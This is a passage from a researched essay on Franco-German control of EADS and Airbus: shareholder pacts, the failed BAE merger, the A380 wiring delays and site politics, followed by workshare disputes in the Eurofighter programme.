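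The agreement of 16 July gave EADS one chairman, Rüdiger Grube of Daimler, and one chief executive, Gallois. Enders moved to head Airbus, with the Frenchman Fabrice Brégier as his deputy. Each country therefore had one of the top two posts at both EADS and Airbus. The nationalities would swap after five years, and the shareholders had already chosen Arnaud Lagardère as the next chairman.

They also changed the board. According to Lagardère's *EADS core shareholders decide on changes in management and leadership structure* (2007), Daimler and Sogeade each gave up two seats to make room for four independent directors. The chief executive could now approve investments of up to €350 million without asking the board, and most board decisions needed only a simple majority. But the French and the German directors both still had to approve the appointment of the chairman and of the heads of EADS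 and Airbus, as well as major strategic and investment decisions.

Sarkozy thus removed the paired posts but left the mutual veto in place. He also failed to get fresh capital for the company. According to domain-b's *EADS management reshuffle after Sarkozy and Merkel meet* (2007), the French government had wanted EADS to be able to issue new shares, but the shareholders declared that no capital injection was necessary.

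According to Lagardère's statement, DaimlerChrysler, Lagardère and the French government made the decision together with EADS management, after consulting the German government. The statement mentions Spain only as the holder of one board seat and as one of the governments that remained committed to the group. This would be expected if two members dominated a third, but it does not prove that they overrode Spain, which is not known to have wanted a different outcome.

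The swap took place on schedule. In June 2012 EADS (2012) announced that Lagardère had become chairman and Enders chief executive, and Brégier was promoted to head of Airbus.

### The merger with BAE that failed

Three months later EADS and BAE Systems confirmed that they were discussing a merger. The industrial case for combining them was old. Le Grand and Ries had argued that more military work would protect EADS from slumps in the airline business. In 2006 EADS earned about three quarters of its revenue from civil products, while Boeing earned more than half of its revenue from defence and space. EADS shareholders were to own 60 per cent of the new group and BAE's shareholders 40 per cent, which would have reduced the French state's stake from 15 per cent of EADS to 9 per cent of the new group.

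The companies gave up on 10 October 2012, when a deadline under British takeover rules expired, saying they could not reconcile the governments' interests. Britain wanted firm limits on state shareholdings. France would not rule out buying more shares, and Germany feared losing jobs and influence to Toulouse and London. Most accounts at the time mainly blamed Merkel's government.

If those accounts are right, the German government stopped the merger even though it was the only one of the three governments with no formal right to do so. The French state had its binding veto through Sogeade, and the British government held a special share in BAE. The German government had no vote in EADS because Daimler cast the votes of the entire German block, including the public investors' share. But the German government had influence outside the voting rules. A merged company would have depended on German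 orders and development loans. Daimler also had little reason to defy the government, because it had agreed in principle in November 2011 to sell part of its interest to KfW, the German state's development bank.

The failed merger is also the clearest case of deadlock in the company's history, since the opportunity lapsed before the governments could agree. Over the preceding twelve years, the two sides had agreed on new leaders in 2006 and 2007 and rearranged their shareholdings while keeping the balance between them. But they got stuck over changes that would have altered that balance, such as a single French chief executive or a share issue that France wanted and its partners did not. This kind of deadlock is narrower than a general inability to decide, though it may be expensive for a company in a changing industry.

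For Spain, the arrangement was bilateral dominance by France and Germany, and EADS stated the rule in its public documents every year. The other partners' merger had a similar effect on Britain after 2001, although no rule targeted the British. Of the possible outcomes, dilution fits this period least.

### The reform of 2012 and 2013

On 5 December 2012, eight weeks after the merger failed, the EADS board and the main shareholders agreed to end the pact. Under the terms published by EADS (2012), France and Germany would each hold about 12 per cent and Spain about 4. Daimler and Lagardère could sell their shares freely, and both had done so by the end of April 2013. The public's stake was to rise from 49 per cent to more than 70.

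KfW and other German public bodies bought most of the German holding. In 2000 the German government had been content to let a carmaker, DaimlerChrysler, represent its interests, and DaimlerChrysler had tried to keep the French state out of the company. Twelve years later both governments directly owned equal stakes. Le Grand and Ries had recommended a German state holding in 2007 because they thought it would let the governments limit themselves to guarding their national interests.

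The new articles of association forbid any shareholder, or any group acting together, to hold more than 15 per cent. The founding states, whose combined 28 per cent would otherwise have broken the rule, are exempt. The board's nomination committee proposes its twelve members, at least eight of whom must be independent. No shareholder or group of directors has a veto. Enders said that the board and executives would now decide strategy "without any outside interference from specific shareholders or shareholder concerts".

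The states kept rights over defence. EADS moved sensitive French and German military assets into two separate subsidiaries, one for each country. Each government may approve or reject, but not propose, three outside directors of its own subsidiary. Two of those three must also sit on the main EADS board, so governments have vetted four of the board's twelve members. France kept its veto over the ballistic missile business, but the veto now applies if an outsider acquires more than 15 per cent of the company, instead of 10. France also has similar rights over the missiles that its nuclear bombers carry. EADS promised Spain only that it would negotiate a security agreement.

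A less conspicuous part of the old system survived in a new agreement among the three states, which EADS's *Registration Document 2012* (2013) summarises. If someone proposes to change the articles of association or the board's rules, the French and German holding companies must consult each other. All three states vote for the change if both holding companies favour it, and against it otherwise. The agreement gives the states no right to choose directors or take part in running the company.

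Spain has again committed its votes to whatever France and Germany decide, at least on this subject. The announcement of December 2012 had been more generous, since it allowed any of the three states to ask the others to vote against certain changes. The published summary of the signed agreement gives the decision to France and Germany. (They did undertake to support one qualified Spanish candidate for the board, if Spain put a name forward.)

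The agreement matters because of the majorities that the articles require. Some amendments need 75 per cent of the votes cast, so they fail if states with 28 per cent vote against. Others need two thirds, and the states can block these alone if turnout is below 84 per cent, because their 28 per cent is then more than a third of the votes cast. In practice, either France or Germany can therefore preserve the main rules of 2013 even if every private shareholder wants to change them, although no shareholder has a veto over the company's strategy.

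### Who controls Airbus in 2026

According to Airbus, the same three state holding companies still own the government shares. Of the 792 million shares in issue in the spring of 2026, France and Germany each have about 11 per cent and Spain about 4. Together they hold just over a quarter, which is still enough to block an amendment that needs 75 per cent approval.

| Date | French block | German block | Spanish state | Chairman or chair | Chief executive |
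|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | About 30%, half state and half Lagardère | About 30%, DaimlerChrysler | 5.5% | Arnaud Lagardère (French) and Manfred Bischoff (German) | Philippe Camus (French) and Rainer Hertrich (German) |
| End of 2010 | 22.5%, two thirds state | 22.5%, voted by Daimler | 5.5% | Bodo Uebber (German) | Louis Gallois (French) |
| Spring 2013 | State, moving to about 12% | State, moving to about 12% | Moving to about 4% | Denis Ranque (French) | Tom Enders (German) |
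| Late 2026 | State, about 11% | State, about 11% | About 4% | Amparo Moraleda (Spanish) | Guillaume Faury (French) |

Moraleda, formerly of IBM and the Spanish energy company Iberdrola, succeeded the German René Obermann as chairman on 1 October 2026, according to *Airbus stellt Verwaltungsrat personell neu auf* (2026). The old pact would have barred this appointment because it required the chairman to be French or German and the chief executive to have the other nationality.

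Her appointment supports Enders's view that the reform freed the company. So does a less noticed earlier period, from April 2019 to April 2020, when the chairman, Ranque, and the chief executive, Faury, were both French and the German government had no formal means of objecting. Under the pact, Daimler could have vetoed the pairing, as it had vetoed Chirac's plan for a single French chief executive.

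Two things suggest that the governments kept some influence. For most of the period since 2013, Airbus has had one French and one German leader, first Ranque and Enders and later Obermann and Faury, although no rule required it. Both countries also still watch the balance between French and German managers closely. The Greek aviation writer Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Airbus*, describes a gradual rise in the number of Germans in senior management and a renewed French debate about whether the traditional balance is shifting.

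The pairing of nationalities is weaker evidence of continuing government influence than it looks. In 2006, 38 per cent of EADS employees worked in France and 37 per cent in Germany, so a board that ignored nationality would still have found many of its candidates in those two countries. A stronger argument is that Airbus needs the governments to buy its military aircraft and lend it money for new airliners, and the reform changed neither relationship. The 2012 merger talks had already shown that a government could get its way without a vote. The reform ended the routine use of vetoes over appointments and investments, and removed the private shareholders, particularly Lagardère, who could use those vetoes for their own reasons.

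A harder test may come in 2027. Lars Wagner, the German who runs the airliner business, is the favourite to succeed Faury, according to Atlantico's *Airbus : Lars Wagner, l'Allemand qui pourrait succéder à Faury* (2026). A French national has held at least one of the two top posts since 2000. If the board appoints Wagner while Moraleda is chair, neither post will be held by a French national, and the French government will have to decide whether to accept a choice it no longer has the formal power to block.

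## How Airbus divided its headquarters and factories

France and Germany could own equal shares of EADS but could not divide its sites as evenly. An airliner needs a lead design office and a final assembly line, and for most Airbus models both have been in Toulouse. Germany received a lot of work, much of it in Hamburg, and German politicians and unions fought to keep it.

A site gains influence slowly, as engineers who have finished one model become available to start the next, suppliers settle nearby, and managers tend to put new work where experienced staff already live. Toulouse had a head start because, according to Behrens and Clouet, it had long been a centre of French aircraft development, whereas post-war German industry had become strong in production and quality. EADS encouraged staff to change sites in its early years, but it became harder to find French employees who would move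 to Hamburg or Germans who would move to Toulouse, because of language, schools and attachment to home.

Governments also pay for infrastructure in particular places. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) reports that Hamburg filled in part of the River Elbe so Airbus could enlarge its plant for the A380, and that French taxpayers paid to widen roads and bridges so the wings could reach Toulouse. Neither could get the money back if Airbus moved the work.

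A factory can stay in use after production of the aircraft it was built for ends. Airbus built a large hall in Toulouse for the A380 between 2002 and 2004. The hall now holds two assembly lines for the smaller A320 family, the second of which opened in June 2026. Airbus (2026) expects the two lines to employ nearly 1,500 people. In Wales, Airbus is spending £150 million to convert its former A380 wing plant at Broughton for the A321, according to *Airbus baut ex-A380-Flügelfertigung zu A321-Linie um* (2026).

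### Who builds which part

The partners originally divided the aircraft by section. France made the cockpit and the centre section, where the wings meet the fuselage, and assembled the aircraft. Germany made the toilets and most of the rest of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Behrens and Clouet report that many Germans long regarded this division as a sell-out to French interests, because the French sections contained more advanced technology and added more value.

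Final assembly was the most visible work the partners competed for, and they had to decide where to put it for each new model. They split the A320 family by version. Williams and Ferneyhough write in *Data Points* that Toulouse traditionally assembled the standard A320, while Hamburg assembled other versions, such as the shorter A318 and A319. FlightGlobal reports that country managers at EADS enlisted politicians from their own countries when competing for work.

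Airbus split the assembly of each A380 between Hamburg and Toulouse. Workers in Hamburg built fuselage sections and shipped them to Toulouse, where others added the wings, nose and tail. The aircraft then flew back to Hamburg for its cabin and paint. Airbus officials admitted to The Seattle Times that this was hard to defend on purely industrial grounds. Tim Clark, the president of Emirates, the largest A380 customer, said that Airbus could build aircraft 20 to 30 per cent more cheaply if it rearranged its sites. As a buyer, he had an interest in lower costs, but the officials' admission suggests his criticism had some merit.

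### How the A380 wiring failed

Each A380 contains more than 500 kilometres of wiring, with about 98,000 wires and 40,000 connectors. Technicians bundle the wires into harnesses and install these in the fuselage sections before the sections are joined. Airbus engineers relied on a digital mock-up, a shared computer model of the whole aircraft, to check that everything would fit.

Noël Forgeard, then head of Airbus, asked engineers in every country to use the same design software, Catia 5, from the French firm Dassault Systèmes. The German engineers refused and kept the older Catia 4. Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* adds that the Spanish offices also used the old version, while the French and British used the new one. According to The Seattle Times, the old version showed parts in only two dimensions. Hamburg's wiring changes either did not reach the shared mock-up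 or went in with errors.

The consequences appeared when production began in mid-2004. Some wires were too short to connect the main fuselage to the nose, and others were too thick to bend where the design required. Sections reached Toulouse with their wiring unfinished, so workers had to complete it on the final assembly line, where it was much harder to reach; some bundles, for example, ran behind air-conditioning ducts. Every change also had to be entered in the production records and the computer model.

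Airbus disclosed the delays in stages. It postponed deliveries by about six months in 2005 and by another six or seven in June 2006 (European Sources Online, 2006). EADS shares fell 26 per cent in a day. In October Airbus added another year, bringing the total to about two years, and cut planned deliveries for 2007 from nine aircraft to one.

The Seattle Times put the cost to EADS at $6.1 billion in operating profit over four years. The cargo airline FedEx cancelled its order for ten aircraft and turned to Boeing. Fortune's *Anatomy of an A380* (2007) counted 166 net orders, when an estimated minimum of 400 was needed to break even, so Airbus could hardly risk losing more customers.

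Airbus kept the assembly line running and had the first 26 aircraft wired largely by hand. Schwartz (2007), in *Big plane, big problems*, found the Toulouse plant working at a quarter of its intended pace that winter, with common software not due until the end of 2008. About 2,000 German technicians worked in Toulouse alone, alongside 900 French ones, because the assembly instructions existed only in German. The Germans earned much more, and their French colleagues blamed them for the problems. Louis Gallois, who by then ran both EADS and Airbus, had to intervene several times to calm people down.

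### National rivalry and ordinary mistakes

Airbus first explained the A380's wiring problems in detail at the Farnborough air show in 2006, and its explanation had nothing to do with nationality. The programme chief, Tom Williams, said designers had underestimated how much airlines would want to customise their aircraft. AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006) reports that he also blamed a poor mock-up, in which brackets did not fit and there were walls where the drawings showed open space. The A380 used a lot of aluminium wire, which shortens more than copper when it bends, and a cable running the length of the aircraft could end up half a metre short.

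Andreas Fehring, a German engineer whom Airbus sent to Toulouse to sort out production, told Kingsley-Jones that the company had tried to customise aircraft while speeding up production. Fehring had previously led the team in Hamburg that managed cabin customisation, so he may have been reluctant to blame Hamburg. But a company with all its engineers in one country could have made all of these mistakes.

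Others see national rivalry as the main cause of the wiring problems. Fortune's *Dissecting the A380's troubles* argues that the countries' competition for jobs created the conditions for them. Jean-François Knepper, a French union leader in Toulouse, accused the Germans of hiding the trouble to save German jobs. Gallois later told FlightGlobal that the A380 had shown EADS was not managing its problems as an integrated company.

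Williams had changed his emphasis by December 2006, when he told The Seattle Times that German engineers had entered their work in the mock-up in ways that distorted the results. His two explanations are compatible, because the split in software probably contributed to the poor mock-up he described at Farnborough.

Aviation Strategy's *Pitfalls of economic nationalism* (2006) compares Airbus with Boeing, whose factories fell into chaos in 1997 and 1998 when it introduced a new production system. A company can therefore lose control of its factories without national rivalry. Boeing dismissed the head of its airliner business within four months, and his successor soon restored order. The comparison is a little unfair to Airbus because it had to redesign wiring inside half-built aircraft, but Boeing's managers did not have to consider which country would lose work.

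Ordinary mistakes can account for most of the wires that did not fit. Division along national lines better explains why Hamburg was still using different software years after the head of Airbus had asked for a common system, and why so many errors surfaced only when the sections came together in Toulouse. Distance matters less than it may seem, since Boeing spread its work even farther, as Behrens and Clouet point out.

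Airbus designed the wiring of its next airliner, the A350, entirely in three dimensions with common tools, according to Dassault Systèmes, which sells them. It still built the aircraft in several countries. That suggests the partners could have divided work on the A380 successfully if someone had been able to impose one set of tools. But EADS had also replaced its paired chief executives by then, so the software may not fully explain the improvement.

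### Power8

In February 2007 Airbus announced Power8, a plan to cut 10,000 jobs and save €2.1 billion by 2010. France was in the middle of a presidential election, and every candidate promised to defend French jobs. The Germans were already alarmed because Christian Streiff, who ran Airbus for a few months in 2006, had suggested on a visit to Hamburg that all A380 production might move to France. Gallois told the head of the German works council that he had ruled nothing out, but that he understood what moving work from Hamburg to Toulouse would mean. The council's head took this as a promise, and Hamburg kept its part of the A380.

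Airbus and EADS planned to sell plants at Méaulte and Saint-Nazaire in France and at Nordenham, Varel and Augsburg in Germany, but all five sales fell through. Politics stopped one possible sale, when the German side turned down an American bidder, Spirit AeroSystems, because it feared losing expertise. The rest might have failed for financial reasons anyway. OHB, another bidder for the German plants, and the French firm Latécoère both lacked the money, and the weak dollar made any deal harder.

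EADS put the three German plants into one new subsidiary and the two French plants into another. It promised to preserve jobs at the German plants until 2013 in return for higher productivity and yearly savings. Airbus has since bought some of Spirit's own industrial assets (Airbus, 2025), and all five plants were still on its list of locations in January 2026. EADS did sell the German plant at Laupheim, for about €200 million, and part of the British wing plant at Filton. GKN, the British company that bought the Filton operations, promised to keep production there.

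The job cuts caused more resentment than the sales. French sites began cutting jobs quickly, but German employees' legal right to a say in company decisions slowed the cuts in Germany. French workers feared they would bear all the cuts. Tom Enders then revised the plan and reduced the German cuts, which infuriated the French unions, according to domain-b. In November 2008 German unions went on strike and won demands that management had refused to grant French unions.

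The German government also used its military orders as leverage. At the end of 2007, its economy minister threatened to cancel them if EADS moved much of its German production abroad.

Spain had less success. Its government opposed Airbus's takeover of the Spanish-based military transport division. The governments of Spain, Andalusia and Seville also wanted to protect the €350 million they had put into the Seville assembly plant. Gallois went ahead but assured the Spaniards that the division would keep separate accounts and that a Spaniard would run military aircraft production. The plant stayed in Seville, but the division lost its independence.

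### Paris, Munich and Toulouse

Airbus ran its airliner business from Toulouse, but its parent, EADS, had headquarters in both Paris and Munich. FlightGlobal reports that EADS duplicated important functions, staff and facilities to preserve parity between France and Germany.

In late 2008 managers considered merging EADS with Airbus and moving both head offices to Toulouse. According to an insider quoted by Behrens and Clouet, they dropped the idea because they expected the German side to refuse. The same insider thought the founders should have chosen a single headquarters in 2000, and that by 2008 a move would have needed Berlin's approval. Germany thus kept the Munich headquarters for several more years, apparently without having to vote on the move.

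As chief executive of EADS, Enders made clear that he wanted a simpler structure, and the ownership reform of December 2012 gave him his chance. FlightGlobal took the deal to mean that Munich would no longer be a joint headquarters, which it considered a symbolic victory for Enders. The French presidency announced that the headquarters would "stay" in Toulouse, although only Airbus, not EADS, already had its headquarters there. The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* reports that Marwan Lahoud, the head of strategy at EADS, was more careful, saying that moving the operational headquarters was a decision for the board.

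The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, publicly welcomed the overall agreement as balanced and true to the spirit in which the partners had founded EADS. Her government was about to gain a direct stake equal to France's, which probably made the loss of the Munich headquarters easier to accept. It also helped that the chief executive proposing the move was German, since a French one would have seemed to be taking the company home to France.

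Germany kept much of the defence business. Airbus says it employs about 14,100 people in defence and space in Germany, and its main sites there include Ottobrunn, just outside Munich. But since the reform, the company's top managers have been based in Toulouse, beside its main airliner site.

### Whether equal shares hid a French advantage

France has no great advantage in jobs. The employment figures below are for 2024 (Airbus, 2026), and the assembly lines are those operating in June 2026.

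| Country | Traditional part of the aircraft | Airbus employees, 2024 | A320-family assembly lines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Cockpit, centre section, final assembly | More than 54,000 | 2 |
| Germany | Most of the fuselage, some final assembly | More than 52,000 | 4 |
| Spain | Tail | Almost 14,000 | None |
| Britain | Wings | More than 12,000 | None |

The other four lines are in the United States and China. Airbus's country brochures give higher figures, 56,000 for France and divisional totals that add up to almost 57,000 for Germany. Only the lower figures fit its total of 131,513 for the four countries.

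The kind of work is less evenly divided. Hamburg has twice as many assembly lines as Toulouse for Airbus's best-selling aircraft, but Toulouse assembles the large A330 and A350, and Behrens and Clouet noted in 2009 that the large models earned the highest margins. Toulouse has also begun assembling the A321, once a Hamburg speciality. About 33,000 of the French employees work in the region around Toulouse, far more than at any German site. From 2029 Airbus plans to build a new plant next to its Toulouse base for engine pylons, the structures that hold the engines to the wings, according to *Airbus plant neues Pylonenwerk bei Toulouse* (2026).

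The largest gap is in purchasing. In 2024 Airbus spent €18.8 billion with French suppliers and nearly €9.9 billion with German ones. Some of this difference would exist wherever the headquarters were, because France has a large aerospace industry. But that industry grew partly around Airbus, and its suppliers now give Airbus another reason to stay in France.

France has an advantage in siting that predates EADS, and Germans had complained about it for decades. Strauss-Kahn had meant the merger to protect that advantage, and equal ownership then made the existing distribution of sites hard to change. Germany could usually prevent work from leaving, as it did with the A380 and to some extent with Power8. It had much less success in bringing design leadership to Hamburg, which would have required France to give something up.

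The best argument on the other side is that Germans ran finance, human resources, commercial aircraft and defence at Airbus, as Atlantico pointed out in October 2026. Executives can change the balance between sites if they stay long enough, but they are easier to replace than a design office.

Airbus's planned successor to the A320 family will show how much Toulouse's advantage still matters. During Power8, management planned to make Hamburg the central assembly site for both the A320 and its successor. Airbus now says it is directing the new aircraft largely from France. That would still allow assembly in Hamburg but would leave many of the important design decisions in Toulouse. In June 2026 the German economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said that German industry must have a fair share of the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Germany Striving To Secure Role In Airbus' NGSA Future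 Narrowbody* (2026).

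## Eurofighter and work in proportion to orders

Germany's demand for a fair share of the next Airbus is political. In military programmes, partner states often write such demands into their agreements. Under a rule called *juste retour* (fair return), each country's industry gets a share of the work that matches what its government pays or orders. The Eurofighter partners based shares on the number of aircraft ordered, so a state that ordered 250 out of 765 could claim about a third of the work.

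Dividing work in proportion to orders makes it easier for governments to get money for a joint aircraft, because most of the money will go to workers at home. It also protects weaker industries from a dominant partner. But the partners divide the work years before they have to pay for the aircraft. A state can promise a large order, receive design work and equip factories in return, and later buy fewer aircraft. By then the others depend on its factories, and moving the work would delay everyone. The state must still pay its share of development, but its smaller order makes each aircraft more expensive for its partners as well as for itself.

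*Juste retour* also allocates work without regard to who can do it. *Eurofighter Typhoon Part 1* (Ritchie, 2025), a history published by the Royal Air Force's historical branch, gives the example of Spain, which was due 13 per cent of the work. In 1988 the British ambassador in Madrid warned that the Spanish engine contractor, SENER, had no real technical capability and that its factory site was still an empty field. Spain's industry minister worried about paying for plant that would be redundant within ten years. Spain signed the development agreement almost six months after its partners, and Rolls-Royce later joined SENER in setting up a new company to do the work.

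### The split of 1985

Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began discussing a joint fighter in 1983. France's Dassault was already working on its own design, which became the Rafale. France cared more about ground attack and raised the possibility of flying from aircraft carriers, while the other four mainly wanted a fighter for air combat.

The argument came to centre on the aircraft's empty weight. France first favoured about 8.5 tonnes and British military advisers about 10.5, and in July 1984 ministers settled on 9.5. Industry soon reported that an aircraft of that weight could not do everything the five air forces wanted. Four of the companies proposed adding a quarter of a tonne. Michael Heseltine, the British defence secretary, doubted that so small a difference could decide the matter, but a senior British officer expected it to grow to three quarters of a tonne in service.

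The choice of weight also affected which firms would lead. The lighter aircraft was close to Dassault's own design and suited an engine from the French company SNECMA. Dassault refused to share technical information until the other governments had committed to a project it would lead. In June 1985 France asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director. Heseltine told Margaret Thatcher that this would amount to French domination. But a cabinet committee had instructed him to seek the lead on the engine for Rolls-Royce and to block France on the airframe.

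The partners also disagreed about how to count orders. One proposal gave Britain, France and Germany 24.5 per cent of the development work each, but France wanted more because its navy would also need aircraft. British Aerospace wanted shares to follow each government's committed purchases rather than the exports one partner hoped to win. Dassault was by far the most successful exporter among the companies.

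On 2 August 1985, after a meeting in Turin, Britain, Germany and Italy agreed to go ahead without France. They took 38, 38 and 24 per cent of the work respectively, and revised these shares after Spain joined in September. France built the Rafale alone, though it spent several years looking for partners. The aircraft cost France far more than it had expected, but the programme was simpler to manage because almost all the work was done in France.

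Ritchie thinks the Eurofighter probably benefited from France's departure, because four partners were hard enough to manage and a leading member would have done more damage by leaving later. He relies on British records, which mostly describe the French as frustrated negotiators saw them. But he has good evidence that France was the obstacle to starting. The other four companies told ministers in June 1985 that they already agreed on a design and on how to run the project. France was the only member that could realistically build a fighter by itself, so it could wait.

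After France left, the remaining partners were soon quarrelling. In January 1986 the companies reported that an aircraft meeting the full requirement would weigh more than 10.5 tonnes, but Germany, worried about cost, insisted on the 9.75 tonnes agreed at Turin. They did not settle on a maximum of 10 tonnes until July 1987. They also argued for well over a year about which existing engine should power the first prototypes. When they signed the main development contracts in November 1988, they were nearly two and a half years behind their original plan. France's departure had removed the one member that insisted on leading, but it left nobody with the authority to settle disputes.

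### The radar dispute

The partners signed those contracts before they had chosen a radar. Britain, Italy and Spain wanted the ECR-90, a new design from a group led by the British firm Ferranti. Germany wanted the MSD-2000, which the German firm AEG was developing from the American APG-65. The German air force had already chosen the APG-65 for its Phantom fighters, and the government had won political support for that purchase partly by promising that the new fighter's radar would share much with the APG-65.

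Both radars met Germany's military needs, but according to British officials only the ECR-90 met the requirement all four air forces had signed. Germany's main objection was financial. If the radar was late, its makers would cover only about 13 per cent of the resulting costs elsewhere in the programme. The German firm MBB had to fit the radar into the aircraft, so Germany stood to lose the most. It asked the British government for a guarantee in the summer of 1989. Britain refused, partly because a subsidiary of another British company, GEC, belonged to the rival group. The sum Germany wanted covered rose from about 100 million Deutschmarks in June to 220 million in August.

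By the end of that year the companies were building prototypes, and Italy and Spain feared that the delay would raise prices. Germany said it might fit the APG-65 to its own aircraft. Britain considered threatening to proceed with a three-nation ECR-90, a threat Ritchie calls empty. GEC made a settlement possible in January 1990 by buying Ferranti's radar business for £310 million. The radar's makers then agreed to cover Germany's extra costs up to 200 million Deutschmarks, and officials of the four countries signed the agreement in May.

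Much of this looks like hold-up. The contracts had left the choice of radar open, the partners had spent heavily in the meantime, and Germany obtained a guarantee that it had not had in 1988. But its fears about Ferranti proved justified. In September 1989 the firm revealed losses of £215 million after discovering fraud in an American company it had bought, and the head of British defence procurement admitted that even Britain could not give Ferranti such a large contract at the time. Germany was probably both protecting itself against a real risk and exploiting its veto.

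Three of the four members could not impose their choice of radar, so no majority controlled the project. London and Bonn did most of the bargaining, but Italy and Spain already preferred the radar that won, so the dispute is not a clear case of two members deciding for the rest.

### Germany's attempt to leave in 1992

When the British government approved development in April 1988, the defence secretary, George Younger, warned his colleagues that withdrawing later could be very expensive. He also saw an advantage, because the same terms would make the partners unlikely to let Britain down.

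Germany tested those terms four years later. The Cold War had ended, reunification was expensive, and the German defence minister, Volker Rühe, wanted to replace the aircraft with a lighter, cheaper one. But Germany had signed binding commitments with penalties for withdrawal, had already spent a lot on development, and had many jobs at stake. It stayed and bargained for a cheaper programme. In December 1992 the four defence ministers agreed on what Hansard (1995) calls a "reorientation" of the project, with revised fixed-price contracts. The aviation journalist Jeziorski describes the change as a downgrading and extension of the programme. The new contract also tied payments to milestones.

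The exit terms therefore worked as Younger had hoped, but they could not make Germany want to buy the aircraft. The partners had committed only to development, so the others still needed Germany's consent and orders to begin production. Each side had some leverage over the other, but the terms shifted in Germany's favour, as the theory of hold-up would predict, because Germany had less need of this particular aircraft. As early as 1987 some in Bonn had wanted to look at American fighters, while Britain considered the available ones inadequate.

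Shortly before two German parliamentary committees were to consider the funding, Britain tried to put pressure on Germany by announcing that it was committed in principle to production. Sources in Bonn told FlightGlobal that the announcement was "aimed at Germany".

### Promised orders and shares of the work

The partners set the development shares in 1988 according to how many aircraft each said it would buy. They set new shares for production in 1997, after several had lowered their orders. The last two columns of the table show the orders each partner had placed by 2011 and the share of the work those orders would have given it.

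| Country | Declared order, 1988 | Development share | Planned order, 1997 | Production share | Ordered by 2011 | Share on those orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37.4% | 160 | 33.9% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29.0% | 143 | 30.3% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 19.5% | 96 | 20.3% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14.0% | 73 | 15.5% |
| Total | 765 | 100% | 620 | 100% | 472 | 100% |

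Britain's first declared order looks high. Its share of the work was based on an order of 250 aircraft, according to Hansard (1995), but the paper on which British ministers approved development gave the cost of 200. If Britain had declared 200 and the other orders had stayed the same, it would have been due 28 per cent of the work instead of 33. The ministry may have expected to buy the other 50 later, but it had not asked the cabinet for the money.

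By the mid-1990s Germany planned to buy only 140 aircraft but still had a third of the development work. An order of 140 would have entitled it to 21.4 per cent of the work if the others had kept to their 1988 figures, or 24.1 per cent on the smaller orders they settled on in 1997. Jeziorski reports that programme officials expected Germany to raise its order to about 180 to keep around 30 per cent of production. Germany did raise its order, and a British minister told Parliament that this had "largely resolved" the workshare question (Hansard (1996)). The production shares in Hansard (1998) are exactly proportional to planned orders, with Germany receiving 29.03 per cent for 180 of the 620 aircraft.

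At this point the rule had worked, because Germany had to promise 40 more aircraft to gain about five percentage points of the work. But it did not yet have to buy them. Doyle reports that the partners' umbrella contract covered 620 aircraft, with firm orders for only the first 148. In 2009 a new German coalition declined to buy the last 37 aircraft Germany had promised to take, according to Defence IQ's *Germany Opts Out of Tranche 3b Eurofighters*. That left Germany with 143, three more than it had planned before raising its order. If the other partners had bought everything they promised, 143 aircraft would have entitled Germany to 24.5 per cent of the work, 4.5 points less than its production share.

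Germany did not end up with more work than its orders justified, however, because the other partners cut their orders too. Britain made the deepest cut after 1997, from 232 aircraft to 160. Based on the 472 aircraft the partners eventually ordered, Germany would have been entitled to slightly more than its production share, and Britain to 3.5 percentage points less than its own. The 1997 agreements included ways to correct imbalances between the work a country did and the work it was due, but these did not remove the advantage of a large early promise, since Britain kept its entitlement after cutting its order.

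Britain still has that entitlement. Germany has since ordered another 58 aircraft, for a total of 201, more than it promised in 1997. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that British industry would nevertheless get 37 per cent of the work on new German and Italian aircraft, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK industry confirmed for 37% share of new Typhoon builds*. With only Germany's additional orders added to the earlier total, Britain's 160 aircraft are about 30 per cent of those the partners have ordered, so German taxpayers are supporting British jobs based on orders that Britain never placed.

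### Four assembly lines and four approvals

Each partner has its own final assembly line. Eurofighter's *The Programme* lists them as Warton in England, Manching in Germany, Turin in Italy and Getafe in Spain. A single line could have assembled all the aircraft, but three of the countries would have had to trust the fourth with the most visible part of the work, much as the Airbus partners in Hamburg and Toulouse had to trust each other.

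Even with four assembly lines, the partners depend on each other because each country makes parts for the whole fleet. Janes reports that even a 38-aircraft order placed by Germany alone, with assembly in Manching, would use parts from plants in all four countries. This makes it hard for the partners to exclude a member that cuts its order, and any member's new order brings work to the others.

Upgrades require the consent of all four governments. *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the governments were supposed to decide within 40 working days but often struggled to do so. Some important upgrades took up to seven years to agree and deliver. The partners also wanted different things from the aircraft. Britain had a more urgent need to attack ground targets, and it flew its Typhoons more. The Royal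 Air Force flew them for 10,000 hours in 2008–09, while none of the other air forces reached 4,000.

Two British upgrades allow a rough comparison between working alone and working with partners. In June 2004 Britain asked industry to give its earliest Typhoons a ground-attack capability. No other country took part, and the aircraft were ready for combat in July 2008, about four years later. In April 2005 Britain asked for a similar upgrade to the next batch, this time with its partners. Industry needed a year to produce an acceptable proposal, all four countries had to agree on the use of test aircraft, and delivery was not due to begin until June 2012, more than seven years after the request. The joint upgrade was larger and cost Britain £445 million, compared with £119 million for the first, so working with partners does not explain all of the extra time.

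Maintenance shows the same difference. Britain's own contracts with BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce were largely meeting their targets, but there were problems with the spares and repairs that the four countries bought together. When Britain ordered spares for a deployment to the Falkland Islands, 70 per cent arrived on time. The RAF took parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. It also fell short of its planned flying hours, partly because of the problems with spares, and in 2010 it temporarily grounded five pilots who had not flown enough.

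### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office had already criticised the project's management in 1995. Barrie reports that its audit called the arrangements "cumbersome and bureaucratic" and found that the Eurofighter company could not impose its authority when problems arose. The project was then three years late, and Britain's expected costs were £2.2 billion over budget. The Independent linked work-sharing to an overrun of £662 million in development alone.

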